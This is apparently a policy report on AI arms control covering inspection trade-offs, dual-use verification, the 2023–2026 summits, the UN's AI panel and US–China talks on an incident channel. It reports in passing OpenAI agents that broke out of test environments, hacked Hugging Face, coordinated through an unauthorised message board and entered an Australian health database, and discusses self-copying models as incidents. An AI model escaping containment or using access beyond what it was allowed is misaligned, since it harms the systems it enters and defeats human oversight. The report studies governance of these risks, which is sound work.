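Suppose, in the model, that inspections able to detect more than half of all attempts to cheat would also make an attack tempting. The two states could agree on inspections that catch between 22 and 50 per cent of attempts if arming were slow, but no level of inspection would satisfy both if it were fast. If inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

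Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest example. It ended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept blocking inspectors from Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The CIA was trying to overthrow him at the time and had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

States can avoid the problem by limiting weapons they can see from outside. In 1922 the great powers capped their battleships without inspections, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. They could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

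Better inspection methods can also help countries agree on a treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. The INF Treaty instead gave inspectors access to fewer places. At a missile factory, they used a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

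Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes it a common obstacle, though not necessarily the main one in each race. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals must first be open to a deal, and that good inspections alone cannot make them willing.

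### What inspectors could learn in a data centre

Inspectors counting the chips in a large AI data centre might also learn about a company's training methods, its customers' data, or military work on the same machines. They could also find weak points in the power supply and cooling, which would be useful for sabotage. A state that expects its rival to attack its data centres, as supporters of deterrence propose, has a particularly good reason to keep inspectors out.

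*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies to find out which ones states can limit. It looks at how easily an outsider can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles after 1970: the best prospects | Warships and aircraft: some treaties, with few or restricted inspections |
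| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear fuel: treaties with thorough inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no treaties |

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is widely used in both sectors. They suggest regulating how states use AI rather than what they build. This would avoid most inspections, but governments could respond only after the damage was done, which would be too late if a system had escaped human control.

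Baker, who did the research as a contractor for OpenAI, is more optimistic about a narrower treaty covering only training on thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors would check the chips and a tamper-proof record of their activity, without reading the models. States have accepted comparable risks before. Almost all report where their civilian nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads through soft covers that hid the design, but no equivalent method is ready for AI chips.

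These conclusions differ less than they seem to. Vaynman and Volpe write about military AI in general, most of which nobody could identify by looking at a chip. But a treaty can cover an earlier stage, as nuclear treaties do when they have inspectors track bomb fuel. Coe and Vaynman explain that a ban on making the fuel is easier to check than a ban on turning it into bombs, because fuel plants are few and large, while bombs could be made at many military bases.

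The comparison with nuclear fuel has an important weakness, because a data centre can do thousands of jobs while a fuel plant does only one. Governments could require companies to do the largest training runs at separate sites used for nothing else. Separation helped with a similar problem in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union launched military and civilian rockets from similar pads and the Americans insisted on inspecting both. Once the military rockets had moved into underground silos, the Americans could tell the two apart and stopped asking for inspections. AI companies would dislike separate sites because they now save money by using the same chips for training and for serving customers.

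A neutral inspection agency could report only whether a country was complying and keep its other findings confidential. But after the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, China would want strong guarantees that an international inspector was not working for the United States.

### The same rivals and a different weapon

Treaties with good verification often also require states to give up little, so the successful treaties alone can't show which factor matters more. It is more useful to compare treaties that the same rivals signed with those they did not sign at about the same time.

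The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 without reaching an agreement. During those years they signed the SALT II agreement on long-range missiles and the INF Treaty, so bad relations alone can't explain the failures. Vaynman and Volpe attribute them to the difficulty of verifying compliance. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the treaty to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but the Reagan administration thought they would reveal too much about its satellites.

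This is fairly good evidence that checking matters independently, but the comparison is imperfect because Reagan also wanted to build missile defences in space, so he may have valued weapons there more than the missiles he gave up. It is similarly unclear why the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between military and civilian rockets. The Soviet Union had also caught up with the United States in long-range missiles by then, which made a limit easier for it to accept.

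No treaty in this history has made a great power give up a weapon it considered essential to its survival. The successful treaties left each side able to deter the other, or banned weapons that both could do without. They are good precedents for a treaty that slows AI while letting both countries keep powerful models, but they are precedents for a ban on superintelligence only if both governments think superintelligence is more dangerous than useful.

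### The conditions for success and how AI compares

The nuclear comparison has limits that no inspection method can remove. Hatz finds that scholars often raise the Carnegie Endowment's objections about private companies and the lack of a shared fear, and also cite the speed of AI development. Hatz still considers the comparison useful, partly because it can show which policies clearly wouldn't work for AI. Some conditions recur in the successful treaties, but AI meets only a few of them.

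| Condition | Example | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments want to limit the race | SALT I and INF | Not met: neither the US nor China has accepted a slowdown |
| The side that is behind can accept the terms | SALT I, after the Soviet Union had caught up | Uncertain: China is behind and would resist a permanent second place |
| Few states need to agree | The US–Soviet missile treaties | Met for now |
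| The treaty limits something large that inspectors can count | Battleships, missiles and nuclear fuel | Partly met: large data centres, but not small sites or research |
| Checks reveal little else | The sensor in the INF Treaty | Not yet met |
| Cheating takes longer than the response | Battleships, which took years to build | Mostly not met: existing chips can start a banned training run at once |

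Baker recommends that engineers work on ways to check compliance before any government wants a treaty. Governments could also start with a weak inspection system and strengthen it later. The IAEA first inspected only research reactors, then all declared nuclear sites, and began to look for secret ones after the near-disaster in Iraq. It could expand quickly in the 1990s partly because it already had inspectors and some unused legal powers.

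Political will is much harder to prepare in advance. Finke attributes states' acceptance of nuclear inspections to their fear of nuclear war, and notes that Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher. Within a year of the crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground, where tests were hardest to detect from abroad.

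## What governments have agreed on AI so far

AI has not yet caused a scare like the Cuban missile crisis, but governments have been making agreements about it since 2023. These agreements are a test of whether rivals can cooperate while they compete. The more governments give up to join an agreement, the stronger the evidence that they can, so a statement of principles, which requires them to give up almost nothing, is weak evidence.

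### Four summits and a treaty

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could do "catastrophic" harm. Later summits drew more countries but put more emphasis on investment and access to AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI.

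| Agreement | Who joined | Main promise | Binding? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Study the risks of frontier AI together | No | A regular scientific report, and government testing institutes in several countries |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 AI companies at first, one of them Chinese | Set risk thresholds, and don't develop or release a model that would exceed them | No | Many companies published thresholds of their own choosing |
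| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | Mostly European countries, plus others such as the US, Canada and Japan, but not China | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy | Yes, for countries that ratify it | Ratification is up to each country |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | More than 60 countries, including China, but not the US or Britain | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | No | The US began to campaign openly against global rules |
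| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Spread the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation | No | No new obligations |

The Seoul commitments come closest to a limit on capability, because a company that followed them would have to stop developing a model it couldn't make safe. But each company sets its own threshold for unacceptable risk and judges whether it has reached it. National pledges under the Paris climate agreement have the same weakness, because each country sets its own.

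The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vance used the summit to attack excessive regulation, whereas the British government complained that the statement wasn't clear enough about global governance and did too little on national security. Refusing to sign therefore doesn't show whether a government wants weaker or stronger rules, and signing doesn't show much either. The United States joined the New Delhi declaration at the same summit where Kratsios "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and it could do both because the declaration required nothing of it.

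The Council of Europe's convention is binding but has little to do with the AI arms race. It excludes national defence, lets governments exempt work that protects their national security, and lets each one choose how to apply its principles to private companies. The United States signed it under President Biden but has not ratified it, so it is not committed to carrying it out.

### The UN's panel and its yearly meeting

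The UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance are the closest counterparts to the IPCC and the yearly climate conferences. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 without a vote. The panel has 40 experts, with no more than two from any country, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must report every year on AI's capabilities and risks but may not prescribe policies.

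In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's powers, although two of its members are American.

The panel's mid-2026 report was fairly general. *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (Zhang 张, 2026), an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, summarises two of its conclusions: that deploying AI quickly, widely and without controls would bring great risks to society, the economy and the environment, and that countries need good global governance to get the benefits while limiting those risks. Few governments would dispute either conclusion, and neither identifies which capabilities are dangerous.

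In September, as world leaders gathered in New York, the panel published a shorter, more specific paper. It described how the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had broken out of their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by the Center on International Cooperation, cites the paper as part of the background to that week's debates. The panel took about two months to produce its paper, while the IPCC takes several years over each of its main reports.

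Unlike the IPCC, the panel doesn't need governments to approve its text, which saves time but makes its findings easier to dismiss. OpenAI had already spoken publicly about the July attack, so the paper doesn't show that the panel can find out what companies keep secret.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in early July 2026. Guterres called for a global mechanism to govern AI at the meeting, and Zhang reports broad agreement on adaptable rules, technical cooperation, human rights and a smaller gap between rich and poor countries. The Dialogue ends with only a summary by its chairs, whereas climate conferences negotiate decisions that their members adopt. Neither the Dialogue nor the panel covers military AI.

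Chatham House thinks the UN lacks the speed and technical ability to keep up with AI, and that spending cuts have made this worse. It also warns that a body that needs every member's consent tends to settle for whatever the least willing member will accept. This second problem affects the Dialogue but not the panel, because the panel's experts don't need governments to agree on their findings.

### How states answered the executives

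At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the danger that people lose control of it. At that meeting, Amodei, Altman and Delangue asked for common tests, incident reports and narrow agreements. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

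France, which convened the UN Security Council meeting, argued that AI was a matter for the Council because it makes dangerous knowledge about hacking, germs and chemicals easier to get. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and said the international community must now regulate AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the AI executives' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

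Miliband said Britain would use its 2027 chairmanship of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to put the control of AI at the centre of the group's work and seek a single set of global safety standards. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and cannot make binding law. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the United States, which chairs the group in 2026, has asked it not to govern AI at all. Even so, a year of work might produce standards that the other members could adopt without the United States.

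The United States refused the executives' request. Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were not a reason to pause AI's "further development" or to create new global structures. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology.

China took the opposite side. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for shared global governance, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as open to international oversight within the UN. China gives up little by taking this position as long as the United States refuses, because nobody will ask it to let inspectors in. If an American government accepted the idea, China would have to decide how much of its AI industry to show them.

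The United States does make AI agreements, but they concern supply and growth. It leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on chips, minerals and other parts of the AI supply chain. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that at the group's meeting in June, US official Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and urged governments not to view AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". The group currently exists to help its members compete, but it could one day help enforce limits, since they make many of the chips that a treaty would cover.

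### From Beijing to Washington

The United States and China began direct talks on AI under Biden. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump took up AI when he visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The two leaders announced boards for trade and investment and spoke of a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". Fudan University (2026) concluded that the visit had brought AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. American specialists were less sure. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists several hostile American steps from around the same time, including a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese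 organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

The summit in Washington on 24 September produced something more definite. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had prepared it the weekend before, when he proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the main points of the White House fact sheet:

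- The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November.
- They agreed to create a communication channel for SI incidents.
- They agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments announced the incident channel. They also promised to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. China seems less committed to the new name. In Xinhua's English account of the leaders' next meeting, Xi still talks about artificial intelligence, and only Trump talks about super intelligence.

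Kratsios soon wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but would reject any "globalist scheme of control". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and expected the two sides to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release. This is close to Sheehan's idea of "AI safety in parallel". Bessent did not suggest that either side would have to delay a model that failed the tests.

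### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the official Chinese account. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI and make sure it always stays under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

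Trump said in Shenzhen that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

A day later, the American side alone claimed an agreement on military AI. In a television interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent counted it among the main achievements of the trip. He described it once as meaning that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and once as meaning that AI should not act by itself in "major military actions".

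When a drone picks its own target and fires at a single truck, that is a military decision but hardly the start of a major operation. Bessent's broader version of the agreement would therefore forbid it, while the narrower one would allow it. Either version would go beyond the promise that Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account contains only Xi's general remark about human control, and a promise that only one side has described, on television and in varying words, gives that side little basis for complaint if the other breaks it.

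Nobody could easily check the promise either, because an outsider can't see whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation for ten minutes or approved it in a second. Vaynman and Volpe prefer rules on how states use AI, but under such rules each side has to take the other's word that it is complying.

The competition over chips continued. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers can rent. This addresses the gap Reuters found in the tender documents described earlier. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) adds that Jensen Huang, the best-known critic of the controls, had just resigned as head of Nvidia. Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, but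 Chinese customers had ordered few because they wanted to build up China's own industry. He called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and saw no conflict between that lead and a rule about human involvement in war.

### What the incident channel still lacks

Stan notes that the White House never said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kinds of notice each side would give the other. The announcements from Washington and Shenzhen also leave out who will staff the channel. Whether the channel works will depend largely on how these gaps are filled.

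| Undecided | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What triggers an alert | An AI agent that enters a foreign database by accident may look exactly like a state's hacker |
| Who staffs the channel | A diplomat may need hours to find someone who understands the model involved |
| What a warning has to contain | Details that help the other side defend itself may also reveal a new capability |
| Whether companies must inform their government first | A government can't pass on a warning that it never received |
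| What happens if one side stays silent | Without any penalty, a government may prefer to hide an embarrassing failure |

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a clearer model for an AI alert system. Each country agreed to notify the other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and both knew what they had to report. The nearest equivalent for AI might be an agent that attacks systems in the other country without orders, or a model that copies itself to computers its developer doesn't control. Such events can go unnoticed for days, so an AI alert system would also need rules for reporting suspected incidents.

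A channel between governments is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If one government sees its power grid fail and the other doesn't pick up, the first may take the silence as a sign of guilt.

Despite these problems, both sides have reason to want the channel. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents get into an American water system by mistake. China gains if the United States believes it was an accident, and the United States gains if it can stop the attack sooner. Neither has to slow its own research to get these benefits, so the channel could succeed even if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Its success would be only weak evidence that the two countries would accept limits.

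### A warning in the Communist Party's journal

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published its own account of AI's dangers, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance") by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also says that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly becomes more capable, AI could develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. It warns that military AI shortens the time for decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict, and it argues that no country can manage these risks alone.

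The trust dilemma depends on both governments seeing the danger, and critics of the race have had little direct evidence that China's does. A party journal would be unlikely to print this essay if China's leaders thought it absurd. Because the essay is in Chinese and written largely for officials, it is better evidence than a speech to foreign diplomats, though it is still far from a decision to slow down.

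The essay also serves China's interests. Qing Yuan blames unnamed countries for repeated export controls and exclusive groups, and says the resulting distrust has delayed work on military AI and joint risk assessment. A sceptic such as Dodge or Hochberg could read the whole essay as an argument for lifting American chip controls. The Chinese government may both fear AI and want more chips.

*携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working Together for Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance"), an essay excerpt published on the journal website 求是网, calls for red lines and for AI that always stays under human control. It does not define the red lines, and it opposes a single model of regulation for all countries. Because full agreement is unlikely soon, it proposes building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief.

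Starting with easy projects, such as sharing weather data, makes sense if trust is the main obstacle, but less so if an intelligence explosion may be close, because the governments could use up their remaining time on these projects. Joint work on floods would also give neither side much information about the other's most advanced models.

### Cooperation that leaves the race alone

Throughout 2026, the two governments cooperated and competed at almost the same moments.

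| Meeting | Cooperation on AI | Competition at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | AI entered the leaders' regular talks | The White House accused Chinese organisations of stealing frontier AI |
| Washington, September | A dialogue and an incident channel | Trump told the UN that he would reject efforts to control the technology |
| Shenzhen, November | By Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions | The US tightened its chip controls |

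Rivalry did not prevent China and the United States from talking, which counts against the view that they cannot agree on anything about AI. But none of these agreements limits how capable a model may become, how much computing power a developer may use, or how fast either country may develop AI, and none lets inspectors into a data centre. The same is true of the four summits, the Council of Europe's convention and the UN's new bodies, apart from the thresholds that companies set for themselves in Seoul.

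Xue Lan (薛, 2026), a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more hopeful. He argues in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("The State of Global AI Governance and Its Opportunities") that in 2026 the world moved from forming a consensus on AI to building institutions. This claim has some support, since the UN panel began to publish, the Global Dialogue met, and China opened its World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The Center on International Cooperation also sees progress on three levels, through groups of like-minded countries, the deal between Washington and Beijing, and the UN, which might eventually connect them.

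Governments can set up shared institutions before they agree on limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the treaty on nuclear tests less than two months later. But they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and both built many in between. A similar hotline for AI could work well for years without slowing any country's AI development.

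Nuclear diplomacy has not moved much further lately. EconoTimes reports that when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, they promised talks on nuclear risks but made no new arms-control agreement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.
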